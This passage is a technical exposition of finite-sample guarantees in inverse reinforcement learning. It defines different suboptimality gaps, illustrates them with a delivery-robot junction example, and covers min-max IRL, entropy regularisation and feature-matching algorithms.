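# Finite-sample suboptimality guarantees in inverse reinforcement learning

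## What is learned, and which gap is bounded

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical description of a goal, from the behaviour of an agent pursuing that goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward down and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give driving as their example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes, pedestrians and the kerb, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could write down the right weights for these factors.

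After inferring a reward, the learner usually optimises a policy for it. A finite-sample suboptimality guarantee bounds how much worse than the demonstrator that policy can be when demonstrations are few and the demonstrator makes mistakes. It relates the number of demonstrations to a bound on the loss and the probability of exceeding that bound. "Suboptimality" stands for several different quantities in these theorems, and one can be very small while another is very large.

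### A robot at a junction

The standard model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it for one episode produces a trajectory of states and actions. $J_r(\pi)$ denotes the expected total reward of $\pi$ under the reward $r$, and $J^*_r$ the highest total that any policy can reach. (Some results have no fixed horizon and instead shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step; there $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of $H$.)

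In this example, a delivery robot starts at a junction and has two actions, left and right. Left leads to the street with probability 0.9 and, because the steering can slip, to the footpath with probability 0.1. Right has the reverse probabilities. Once on the street or footpath, the robot stays there whichever action it takes. An episode lasts $H = 11$ steps, one at the junction and ten afterwards. The true reward $r^*$ is 1 for each step on the street and 0 otherwise.

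A policy that presses left with probability $q$ reaches the street with probability $0.1 + 0.8q$ and so earns $1 + 8q$ on average. The best policy earns 9 and the worst earns 1. The demonstrator, $\pi_E$, presses left with probability 0.9 at the junction and picks a button at random elsewhere. It earns 8.2, which is 0.8 short of the best.

Most proofs in the field work with a policy's occupancy measure, the probability $\mu^\pi_h(s,a)$ that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The demonstrator's occupancy measure puts 0.82 on the street and 0.18 on the path at each of the last ten steps. The total reward is linear in it:

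$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected total under every reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "on the street" and "on the path", it is enough to match the expected total of each feature. These totals are called feature expectations, and for the demonstrator they are 8.2 and 1.8. Abbeel and Ng point out that their guarantee depends only on this matching, and that their algorithm may never recover the true reward.

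### Why many rewards fit one behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner is given the MDP without its reward and $n$ trajectories from the demonstrator, and must find a reward $\hat r$ that accounts for them. Ng and Russell gave the problem its usual formulation in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called the main obstacle "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal.

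The simplest example of this ambiguity is a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Scaling is another source, because multiplying $r^*$ by five multiplies every policy's total reward by five and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Potential shaping adds $\Phi_{h+1}(s') - \Phi_h(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ at step $h$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the step and the state that is zero after the last step. Along a trajectory the added terms sum to $-\Phi_1(s_1)$, which depends only on the starting state. In the example, let $\Phi$ be the number of steps left, counting the current one, while the robot is on the street, and zero otherwise. The shaped reward is then 10 when the robot reaches the street and zero afterwards. It looks like a different goal, but it gives every trajectory the same total as $r^*$.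 In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping and positive scaling always preserve the optimal policy, and that any other transformation may change it unless one knows more about the MDP.

Some of this ambiguity remains even after infinitely many demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much. For an optimal demonstrator, the answer depends on whether it takes every optimal action with positive probability. If it does, a button it never presses must be worse than the other, which rules out the zero reward because that reward makes both buttons equally good. Without that assumption, the unpressed button may be just as good, so the zero reward remains possible.

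Some researchers accept the ambiguity and estimate the whole family of rewards. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) estimate the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards under which the demonstrator is optimal. The ambiguity is often harmless for imitation in the same environment, because any reward with the right optimal policy will serve. It becomes a problem when a reward that fits the demonstrations also makes a wrong policy optimal.

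### Three gaps

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the learner optimises for $\hat r$. The *imitation gap*,

$$J_{r^*}(\pi_E) - J_{r^*}(\hat\pi),$$

is the demonstrator's advantage over the learned policy under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng bound this gap, and it is the one that most users of imitation care about. The *demonstrator's shortfall under the learned reward*,

$$J^*_{\hat r} - J_{\hat r}(\pi_E),$$

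measures how badly $\hat r$ fits the behaviour. It contains no mention of $r^*$ or of $\hat\pi$, which is why a learner can estimate it from data. Min-max IRL is the method that picks the reward with the smallest shortfall. The *regret against the true optimum*,

$$J^*_{r^*} - J_{r^*}(\hat\pi),$$

compares the learned policy with the best possible one. It equals the imitation gap plus whatever the demonstrator itself loses under $r^*$, here 0.8. If the demonstrator is optimal, regret and imitation gap coincide, and much of the literature moves freely between them for that reason.

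For four candidate rewards in the junction example, the numbers are these:

| Learned reward | Policy optimised for it | Imitation gap | Demonstrator's shortfall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street pays 1 (the truth) | always left | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Zero everywhere | always right (a tie, broken badly) | 7.2 | 0 | 8 |
| Path pays 0.01 | always right | 7.2 | 0.072 | 8 |
| Path pays 1 | always right | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8 |

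With the zero reward, the shortfall is exactly zero and the imitation gap is 7.2, the largest possible in this environment. The same gap can occur without a tie. A reward of 0.01 for each step on the path makes the wrong choice at the junction the only optimal one, and the shortfall is still only 0.072. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to the reward, while the imitation gap under $r^*$ stays the same.

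The true reward has a shortfall of 0.8 because the demonstrator sometimes errs. A learner that minimised the shortfall over rewards of any scale would therefore rank both the zero reward and the faint path reward above the true reward. Fixing the scale restores the correct order, with a shortfall of 0.8 for the true reward and 7.2 for the path reward. The imitation gap in the first row is negative because a learner with the right reward can outperform an imperfect demonstrator.

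Even with the scale fixed, the shortfall does not determine what the learned policy will do. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), which builds its account of IRL on this shortfall, gives the example of a diner who chooses a muffin over cake and soup. One reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0; another swaps the values of cake and soup. Under both, the diner's choice is 0.01 short of the optimum, but the optimal choice is cake under the first and soup under the second. Choosing the muffin gives no information about which of those two the diner prefers.

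A further argument is thus needed to turn a bound on the shortfall into a bound on the imitation gap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) describe two in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The first shows that the learned policy's trajectories have nearly the same distribution as the demonstrator's, so the two policies have similar expected returns under any bounded reward. The second applies if the true reward $r^*$ belongs to the reward class, the set of rewards the learner may choose from. It reverses the order of choices in the min-max problem, so that the policy is chosen first and the least favourable reward in the class second. A policy that does well under the least favourable reward also does well under $r^*$.

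### Entropy and soft-optimal policies

Many IRL methods change the objective itself, which deals with the zero reward and the ties together. They add a bonus for randomness, so that a policy's score becomes

$$J^\beta(r,\pi) = J_r(\pi) + \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\mathcal{H}(\pi_h(\cdot \mid s_h))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, zero for a fixed choice and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for a fair toss between two buttons. The number $\beta > 0$ is the temperature. Exactly one policy maximises this score, the soft-optimal policy, and it has an explicit form:

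$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V_h(s) = \beta \ln \sum_{a} \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_h(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $Q_h(s,a)$ is the score still to come after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting soft-optimally from then on. Better actions get more probability and worse ones keep some. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the policy concentrates on the best actions. (Skalse and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the temperature, a common source of confusion when comparing formulas.)

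Suppose the reward on the street is $\theta$ per step. At the junction, the value of left exceeds that of right by $8\theta$, since the entropy bonus is the same on the street and the path and cancels. The soft-optimal policy presses left with probability $1/(1+e^{-8\theta/\beta})$. For $\theta = 1$, this equals the demonstrator's 0.9 when $\beta = 8/\ln 9 \approx 3.64$. At that temperature the true reward reproduces the demonstrator exactly, including the mistakes, and its shortfall in the new score is zero. The zero reward has a shortfall of 1.34, because its soft-optimal policy presses left and right with equal probability and the demonstrator is less random than that. The faint path reward has a shortfall of 1.37, so both now rank below the true reward.

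The bargain has a price, which is an assumption about the temperature. A learner that took $\beta$ to be 1 would conclude that the street pays about 0.27 per step. Its soft-optimal policy would be the same, since only the ratio $\theta/\beta$ affects behaviour. Once $\beta$ is given, though, a soft-optimal demonstrator reveals far more than an optimal one, who would press left for any positive $\theta$ and so give away only its sign. According to Skalse and colleagues, what stays hidden is potential shaping and any shifting of reward between possible next states that leaves the expected reward of each action alone. (Which directions of the reward the data can identify becomes important when the environment changes.)

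The problem is well-specified if some reward in the class reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, and misspecified otherwise. The example would be misspecified if the demonstrator also habitually pressed left on the street, because no reward based only on being on the street or the path would produce that habit.

### "With probability at least 1 − δ"

Because demonstrations are random, a learner can pick the wrong reward by chance. Suppose the learner knows the slip probabilities and chooses between two rewards, a reward of 1 for the street and a reward of 1 for the path, by taking the one with the smaller shortfall on the data. It then chooses the street reward if most of the demonstrated trajectories ended on the street, which each one does with probability 0.82. The learner picks the wrong reward 18% of the time with one demonstration, 8.6% with three, and 4.4% with five. The imitation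 gap is 7.2 when it picks the wrong reward and −0.8 when it picks the right one.

So with five demonstrations, the gap is at most zero with probability at least 0.95. In general, the guarantee is that if $n$ is large enough, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The probability is over the random draw of the dataset and any randomness in the algorithm. Among many learners, each with its own five demonstrations, about one in 23 would end up with a robot on the footpath, and the guarantee does not limit how badly that robot does. The expected gap, about −0.45 here, averages these bad cases with the good ones.

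How a learner uses the data also matters. A learner that counted button presses at the junction, instead of where the robot ended up, would go wrong in only 0.9% of datasets of five, because the slip adds noise to the outcome but not to the choice of button.

Abbeel and Ng's theorem is a good specimen of the general form. For rewards linear in $k$ features with values between 0 and 1, they show that

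$$n \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations suffice, for every true reward whose weights have absolute values summing to at most 1, and without assuming that the demonstrator is optimal. The two tolerances behave very differently. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of demonstrations, which is the mark of a slow rate, an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. (Under a fast rate, where the error shrinks like $1/n$, halving $\varepsilon$ only doubles it.) Cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.005 is cheap, since $\delta$ sits inside a logarithm: with 64 features it takes 29% more demonstrations. Confidence is seldom the expensive part of these bounds.

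### Two budgets

The learner above knew how often the steering slips. Without that knowledge, it would have to estimate the slip rate, and demonstrations are a poor way to do so. If the demonstrator always pressed left, its trajectories would never show what the right button does, so the learner would have to press that button itself. IRL therefore uses two kinds of data, trajectories from the demonstrator and transitions that the learner collects in the environment. For this reason, Lazzati and colleagues define sample complexity as a pair of numbers, and *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound for each.

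A demonstration usually takes a person's time, while a transition may take almost no effort to collect in a simulator and a great deal on a real helicopter. Ho and Ermon, whose *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) is a well-known neural-network form of min-max IRL, reported that their method needed little demonstration data but about as much interaction as it had taken to train the demonstrators from the true reward. A claim that a method "learns from a handful of demonstrations" may therefore leave out the large amount of interaction it needs. Papers also count samples in different units. Lazzati and colleagues count whole exploration trajectories, whereas Metelli and colleagues assume a generative model, which lets the learner query any state and action directly. In the junction example, one episode yields eleven transitions, but only the first gives any information about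 the slip.

Behaviour cloning fits a policy directly to the demonstrated actions by supervised learning, with no reward, no model of the dynamics and no interaction with the environment. At the junction it would count how often the demonstrator pressed left, and with nine lefts in ten demonstrations it would reproduce the demonstrator exactly. Its weakness is in states that the demonstrations miss. About one in seven sets of ten demonstrations contains no visit to the footpath, and a policy cloned from such a set has no data on how to act there. This does no harm as long as the buttons do nothing on the path, but if one of them led back to the street, the cloned policy would have to guess which. A learner that knew the transitions could work it out, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) identifies this ability to recover after a wrong turn as what knowledge of the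 dynamics adds to copying.

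## From an error in the reward to a loss in performance

The most direct bound on the imitation gap assumes that the learned reward $\hat r$ is close to the true reward $r^*$ and follows the error through to the policy. Adding and subtracting what both policies earn under $\hat r$ splits the gap into three terms:

$$J_{r^*}(\pi_E) - J_{r^*}(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J_{r^*}(\pi_E) - J_{\hat r}(\pi_E)}_{\text{reward error, demonstrator}} + \underbrace{J_{\hat r}(\pi_E) - J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{planning term}} + \underbrace{J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - J_{r^*}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{reward error, learned policy}}$$

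This identity holds for any two rewards and any two policies. The planning term compares the two policies under the learned reward. It cannot be positive if $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat r$, and it is at most $\varepsilon_P$ if $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon_P$ of optimal. The other terms measure how much $\hat r$ undervalues the demonstrator's trajectories and how much it overvalues those of the learned policy.

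For the delivery robot at the junction, the four candidate rewards split the gap like this:

| Learned reward | Reward error, demonstrator | Planning term | Reward error, learned policy | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street pays 1 (the truth) | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Zero everywhere | 8.2 | 0 | −1 | 7.2 |
| Path pays 0.01 | 8.182 | −0.072 | −0.91 | 7.2 |
| Path pays 1 | 6.4 | −7.2 | 8 | 7.2 |

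The planning column is the negative of the demonstrator's shortfall under the learned reward. Min-max IRL pushes this value towards zero, which does not reduce the sum.

Suppose now that $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $r^*$ for every state, action and step. Each reward-error term is then at most $H\varepsilon$, and

$$J_{r^*}(\pi_E) - J_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \le 2H\varepsilon + \varepsilon_P.$$

The factor 2 is tight. Suppose $r^*$ gives a reward of $2\varepsilon$ for one button and 0 for the other, while $\hat r$ gives $\varepsilon$ for both. Both buttons are optimal under $\hat r$, so a learner that maximizes $\hat r$ may always press the worse one. It then gets $2\varepsilon$ less true reward per step than a demonstrator who always presses the better one.

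### Why uniform accuracy is rare

A reward can be far from $r^*$ and still cause no loss in performance. The shaped reward for the junction is equivalent to $r^*$ for every policy, but differs from it by 10 when the robot reaches the street. The uniform bound then allows a gap of 220, although no gap in this environment exceeds 7.2. A proof can avoid this looseness by comparing $\hat r$ with the nearest shaped version of $r^*$.

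Poor coverage is harder to work around, because demonstrations give information only about places the demonstrator goes. Suppose the junction had a third button that always sends the robot to a shed, where $r^*$ is zero, and the demonstrator pressed it in one episode out of a thousand. Let $\hat r$ be correct everywhere except in the shed, where it gives a reward of 1 per step. Its average error on the demonstrator's trajectories is below 0.001 per step. But the optimal policy for $\hat r$ always goes to the shed, since a certain return of 10 is better than an expected return of 9, and it gets no reward under $r^*$. The learned policy's reward error is 10 and the gap is 8.19.

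A learned reward can have low expected error on its data distribution and still lead to a policy with large regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch and attribute it mainly to the distribution shift caused by policy optimisation. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still permit large regret. The more rarely the data include a bad behaviour, the lower the expected error must be to ensure that the optimised policy avoids it.

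### Bounding the worst reward in the class

Neither difficulty matters to a learner that gives up on recovering $r^*$. Let $\mathcal R$ be the reward class and define

$$D_{\mathcal R}(\pi) = \max_{r \in \mathcal R}\,\big[J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi)\big],$$

the demonstrator's largest lead over $\pi$ under any reward in the class. If $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal R$, then the imitation gap of $\pi$ is at most $D_{\mathcal R}(\pi)$, because $r^*$ is one of the rewards in the maximum. Statisticians call such a quantity an integral probability metric: the largest difference between two distributions in the average of any function from a given class. Here the distributions are the two occupancy measures. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, analyse a large family of imitation algorithms in these terms.

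The larger the reward class, the more closely the learner has to match the demonstrator. If $\mathcal R$ contains every reward with values between 0 and 1, the worst-case reward is 1 wherever the demonstrator goes more often than the learner and 0 elsewhere. $D_{\mathcal R}$ is then the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures, summed over the steps. For this class, *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) gives an expected gap of order $H\sqrt{|S|/n}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, for the policy that best matches the demonstrations. If rewards are linear in a few features, the learner only has to match the feature expectations.

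The drawback of this protection is that the learner copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Let the class for the junction contain all rewards that assign a value between 0 and 1 to the street and a value between 0 and 1 to the path. Always pressing left beats the demonstrator by 0.8 under $r^*$, but its $D_{\mathcal R}$ is also 0.8, because the class also contains a reward for being on the path. $D_{\mathcal R}$ is zero only if the learner presses left 90% of the time, as the demonstrator does.

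Prior knowledge can relax this. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. If every reward in the class favours the street and penalises the path, with weights summing to 1, always pressing left beats the demonstrator by 0.8 under all of them. Syed and Schapire call this assured lead the game value, show that it is never negative, and include it in their guarantee.

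### The game between policy and reward

Minimising $D_{\mathcal R}$ looks like a different problem from min-max IRL, which searches for a reward. They are two sides of one game. Write $L(\pi, r) = J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi)$, and let one player choose the policy to make $L$ small while the other chooses the reward to make it large. Then

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{r\in\mathcal R} L(\pi,r) \;=\; \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\min_{\pi} L(\pi,r).$$

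On the left, the policy player moves first and minimises $D_{\mathcal R}$. On the right, the reward player moves first, and the policy player's best reply to a fixed $r$ is a policy that is optimal for $r$. $L$ then equals minus the demonstrator's shortfall, so the reward player is solving min-max IRL.

The two sides are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem, provided that $\mathcal R$ is convex, closed and bounded. The theorem also requires the policy player's choices to form a convex set and the payoff to be linear in them. Both hold when the choices are occupancy measures. The payoff is linear in the occupancy measure, and Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) prove in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that the occupancy measures of stationary policies are exactly the solutions of a system of linear constraints, so they form a convex set. The constraints balance the flow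 into each state against the flow out of it.

A saddle point is a pair $(\bar\pi,\bar r)$ from which neither player gains by moving:

$$L(\bar\pi, r) \;\le\; L(\bar\pi,\bar r) \;\le\; L(\pi,\bar r) \qquad \text{for all } r\in\mathcal R \text{ and all } \pi.$$

The right-hand inequality implies that $\bar\pi$ is optimal for $\bar r$, and the left-hand one implies that $\bar r$ maximizes $L(\bar\pi, r)$ over the reward class. Setting $\pi = \pi_E$ in the right-hand inequality gives $L(\bar\pi,\bar r)\le 0$. Setting $r=r^*$ in the left-hand one then shows that the imitation gap is at most zero.

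A real learner sees $n$ demonstrations instead of $\pi_E$. Let $\hat L$ be the payoff with $J_r(\pi_E)$ replaced by the average over the data, let $(\bar\pi,\bar r)$ be a saddle point of $\hat L$, and let $\Delta_n$ be the largest error of that average over all rewards in the class. The same steps give

$$L(\bar\pi,r^*) \le \hat L(\bar\pi,r^*)+\Delta_n \le \hat L(\bar\pi,\bar r)+\Delta_n \le \hat L(\pi_E,\bar r)+\Delta_n \le 2\Delta_n.$$

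The argument does not require $\bar r$ to resemble $r^*$. All of the statistical error is in $\Delta_n$, which for linear rewards depends on how quickly feature averages concentrate.

### A shortcut that fails

A common approach to IRL is to estimate the reward and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on it. This preserves only half of the saddle-point property, that the policy is optimal for the learned reward. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) proves that the policy at a saddle point is optimal for the final learned cost (a reward with its sign reversed). However, a policy can be optimal for that cost without being part of a saddle point.

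One state, one step and two buttons are enough to show it. The class contains the rewards that pay $w$ for button A and $1-w$ for button B, with $w$ between 0 and 1. The demonstrator presses each button half the time. The true reward pays 1 for A and 0 for B, so the demonstrator earns 0.5. If A makes up a share $\hat p$ of the recorded presses, the demonstrator's shortfall in the data is

$$\max(w,1-w) - \hat p\,w - (1-\hat p)(1-w) = \begin{cases}(1-\hat p)(2w-1) & \text{if } w\ge \tfrac12,\\ \hat p\,(1-2w) & \text{if } w\le\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

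Once the data contain both buttons (probability 99.8% after ten demonstrations), the only minimiser is $w=\tfrac12$. Under that reward A and B tie, so every policy is optimal, including the one that always presses B and gets zero true reward. The gap is 0.5 after ten demonstrations and after ten million. A fixed rule such as "prefer A" does not help, because the class also contains the reward that is positive only for B, and 50/50 data cannot distinguish the two rewards.

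Moving the reward slightly off the tie does not help either. With $w=0.501$, the only optimal policy is to always press A, and the demonstrator's shortfall is just 0.001. If B is the button that truly gives the reward, the gap is again 0.5. The optimal policy switches from always B to always A as $w$ rises past one half, and the sensible policy of pressing each button half the time is optimal only at $w=0.5$.

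Ties like this are common. The optimal total $J^*_r$ is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of $r$, one for each deterministic policy. The shortfall is therefore piecewise linear in $r$, and unless its minimum lies on the boundary of the reward class, it is usually at a corner where several policies tie. Ties can cause a loss even when the demonstrator is optimal. If the demonstrator always presses A, every $w$ from one half to 1 has zero shortfall, so a solver may return one half, which leaves the learner free to press B and lose 1.

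### Two repairs

One repair is to return a mixture of the policies found during learning. Abbeel and Ng repeatedly find the reward under which the demonstrator beats all the policies collected so far by the widest margin, then add the optimal policy for that reward to the collection. When the margin falls below $\varepsilon$, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. The learner draws one policy from this mixture at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. With $k$ features, a mixture of at most $k+1$ policies is enough.

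Syed and Schapire get the same result with a multiplicative-weights rule. After each round, the rule raises the weight of the features on which the latest policy did worst relative to the demonstrator. The final output is a policy drawn uniformly from those of all the rounds. In the two-button example with even data, the weights start tied, and the learner might press A first. The weight then shifts towards B, the learner presses B, and the weights are tied again. After any even number of rounds, the mixture is half A and half B, and the gap is zero under every reward in the class. The number of rounds grows like $\ln k$, compared with $k\ln k$ for Abbeel and Ng's method.

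Syed and colleagues convert the mixture into a single stationary policy, which removes the need to draw a policy at random. They average the occupancy measures of the component policies and, in each state, choose each action with probability proportional to its averaged occupancy. The resulting policy has the same expected total reward as the mixture under every reward function. They also write the policy player's problem as a single linear program, which finds a stationary policy directly and ran up to a hundred times faster in their experiments.

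The other repair is entropy regularisation. Because the soft-optimal policy is unique, the policy computed from the final reward is the saddle-point policy. Suppose A makes up 55% of the presses and the temperature is $\beta=0.1$. The learned reward is then $w\approx0.510$, and its soft-optimal policy presses A 55% of the time. The gap is at most 0.05, whichever button truly gives the reward, and it shrinks as the share of A presses approaches one half. The learner has to deploy this soft-optimal policy, because optimising the learned reward without the entropy bonus gives "always A" and restores the earlier gap.

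Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the regularised version has a gap of at most $\beta\Delta_H + 2\Delta_n$, where $\Delta_H$ is the largest difference in entropy between two policies. With $m$ buttons, $\Delta_H$ is at most $H\ln m$. If the temperature $\beta$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$, the bias $\beta\Delta_H$ shrinks at the same rate as a sampling error of that order. However, very low temperatures require a more precise computation. In the two-button example, $w$ must be accurate to within about $0.02\beta$ to keep the policy within one percentage point, which is 0.002 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.00002 at $\beta=0.001$.

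The choice of repair also determines what an iterative algorithm should average. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour average the rewards from successive rounds and recompute the soft-optimal policy, which is valid because that policy is unique. Without entropy, averaging the rewards in the two-button game leads back to values near one half, where the problem arose, so the algorithm has to average the policies instead. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, work without the entropy bonus in the objective and let both players take small steps at once, so they don't have to solve the whole decision problem in every round.

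### The performance difference lemma

The arguments so far compare totals over whole episodes. To locate a loss at particular steps, theorists use the performance difference lemma, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Let $V^{\pi'}_h(s)$ be the expected reward still to come when policy $\pi'$ acts from state $s$ at step $h$, and $Q^{\pi'}_h(s,a)$ the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi'$ afterwards. For any reward and any two policies,

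$$J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi') = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E^{\pi}\big[Q^{\pi'}_h(s_h,a_h) - V^{\pi'}_h(s_h)\big].$$

The proof uses a telescoping sum. Along any trajectory of $\pi$, the sum of $r_h + V^{\pi'}_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - V^{\pi'}_h(s_h)$ over all steps equals the total reward minus $V^{\pi'}_1(s_1)$, because the intermediate values cancel and the value after the last step is zero. The expected value of this sum is $J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi')$. Given $s_h$ and $a_h$, the expected value of $r_h+V^{\pi'}_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ is $Q^{\pi'}_h(s_h,a_h)$ by definition, which gives the formula.

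Let $\pi$ be the demonstrator's policy and $\pi'$ the policy that always presses right. At the junction, pressing left is worth 9 and $\pi'$ earns 1, so each left press gains 8. The demonstrator presses left with probability 0.9, so the difference in performance is $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$. Later steps contribute nothing because the buttons do nothing on the street or the path.

Either policy can supply the trajectories, and the choice affects the bound. Swamy and colleagues use both versions:

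- With the demonstrator's trajectories, each mistake costs whatever the learner itself goes on to lose. If the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step and an error can cost up to $H$, the gap can reach order $\varepsilon H^2$. This needs only recorded data, and it is the situation of behaviour cloning.
- With the learner's trajectories, a mistake costs only what the demonstrator would lose after taking over from there. If that is at most $\kappa$, the gap is of order $\varepsilon\kappa H$. The learner must be able to ask the demonstrator what to do in states of the learner's choosing.

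At the junction, $\kappa$ is 7.2 because there is no way to leave the footpath. If one of the buttons led back to the street, $\kappa$ would drop to about one step's reward.

Matching rewards, as in the game above, avoids the $H^2$ without querying the demonstrator, though the learner has to know the dynamics or try them out. Swamy and colleagues bound the gap by $2H\varepsilon$ for a policy within $\varepsilon$ per step of equilibrium. The formula is the same as for a uniformly accurate reward, but $\varepsilon$ now measures how far the learner is from solving the game. They also show that the dependence on $H$ is unavoidable, using an example with a cliff from which the learner cannot return. A learner that steps off at the start with probability $\varepsilon$ loses about $\varepsilon H$ on average, because the fall affects the rest of the episode.

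In the entropy-regularised case, the demonstrator's shortfall equals $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) from the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories to that of the soft-optimal policy. For the zero reward at the junction, this is $3.64\times0.368=1.34$, the shortfall found earlier.

### Planning errors and rewards outside the class

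Planners are imperfect, and a reward class may not contain $r^*$. The performance difference lemma, applied to an optimal policy for $\hat r$, bounds the loss from planning. If every action the learned policy takes has a value within $\eta$ of the best available, the policy's total value under $\hat r$ is at most $H\eta$ below optimal. A planner that acts greedily on value estimates with errors up to $\varepsilon_Q$ loses at most $2\varepsilon_Q$ per step, or $2H\varepsilon_Q$ in total. This loss appears once in the three-term decomposition, as $\varepsilon_P$.

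If $r^*$ is outside the class, let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the class nearest to it, at a distance of at most $\varepsilon_R$ per step. The three-term identity with $\tilde r$ in place of $\hat r$ gives

$$J_{r^*}(\pi_E)-J_{r^*}(\pi) \le D_{\mathcal R}(\pi) + 2H\varepsilon_R .$$

Here the uniform bound is useful after all, because $\varepsilon_R$ describes the best reward in the class and not the one the learner happened to find. Abbeel and Ng state that their method loses performance in proportion to this error. Syed and Schapire work out the full account for discounted rewards:

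$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; 3\varepsilon' + \varepsilon_P + 2\varepsilon_F + 2\varepsilon_H + \frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the total allowance, $\varepsilon_F$ the error in computing the learned policies' feature expectations and $\varepsilon_H$ the error from cutting demonstrations short. Only $\varepsilon'$ falls with more demonstrations and more rounds of the algorithm. At $\gamma=0.99$, a misfit of 0.01 per step in the reward class costs up to 2, on a scale where total reward can reach 100.

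If the learner may only use policies from a limited set, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a further term, the smallest value of $D_{\mathcal R}$ that any policy in the set achieves. In the two-button example, this term is 0.5 if the learner must choose either "always A" or "always B" and cannot mix them. A larger reward class reduces $\varepsilon_R$, but it also gives the reward player more ways to exploit chance patterns in the demonstrations, which raises $\Delta_n$.

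## Counting demonstrations when rewards are linear in features

At a saddle point, the imitation gap is at most $2\Delta_n$, where $\Delta_n$ is the largest error, over all rewards in the class, in estimating the demonstrator's total reward from $n$ demonstrations. Suppose the reward is $w\cdot\phi(s)$, a weighted sum of $k$ known features. A policy's total reward is then $w\cdot\phi(\pi)$, where the vector $\phi(\pi)$ holds its feature expectations. Let $\phi_E$ be the demonstrator's feature expectations and $\hat\phi_E$ the estimate of them from averaging over the $n$ demonstrations. The error in the demonstrator's estimated total reward is $w\cdot(\hat\phi_E-\phi_E)$, so the learner has to estimate only $k$ numbers, regardless of how many states the environment has.

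### Closing in on the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm adds policies to a collection until the demonstrator's margin over them is at most $\varepsilon$. In the max-margin version, each round finds the weights $w$, with $\|w\|_2\le 1$, that give the largest margin $t$ for which $w\cdot\hat\phi_E \ge w\cdot\phi(\pi_j)+t$ holds for every policy $\pi_j$ collected so far. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest possible strip, uses the same calculation. The max-margin version needs a quadratic-programming solver, but the projection version doesn't. The projection version tracks a point $\bar\phi$, which starts at the feature expectations of an arbitrary first policy, and uses $w=\hat\phi_E-\bar\phi$ as the weights. After computing the optimal policy for these weights, it moves $\bar\phi$ to the point nearest $\hat\phi_E$ on the line through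 $\bar\phi$ and the new policy's feature expectations. The margin $t$ is the distance between $\hat\phi_E$ and $\bar\phi$.

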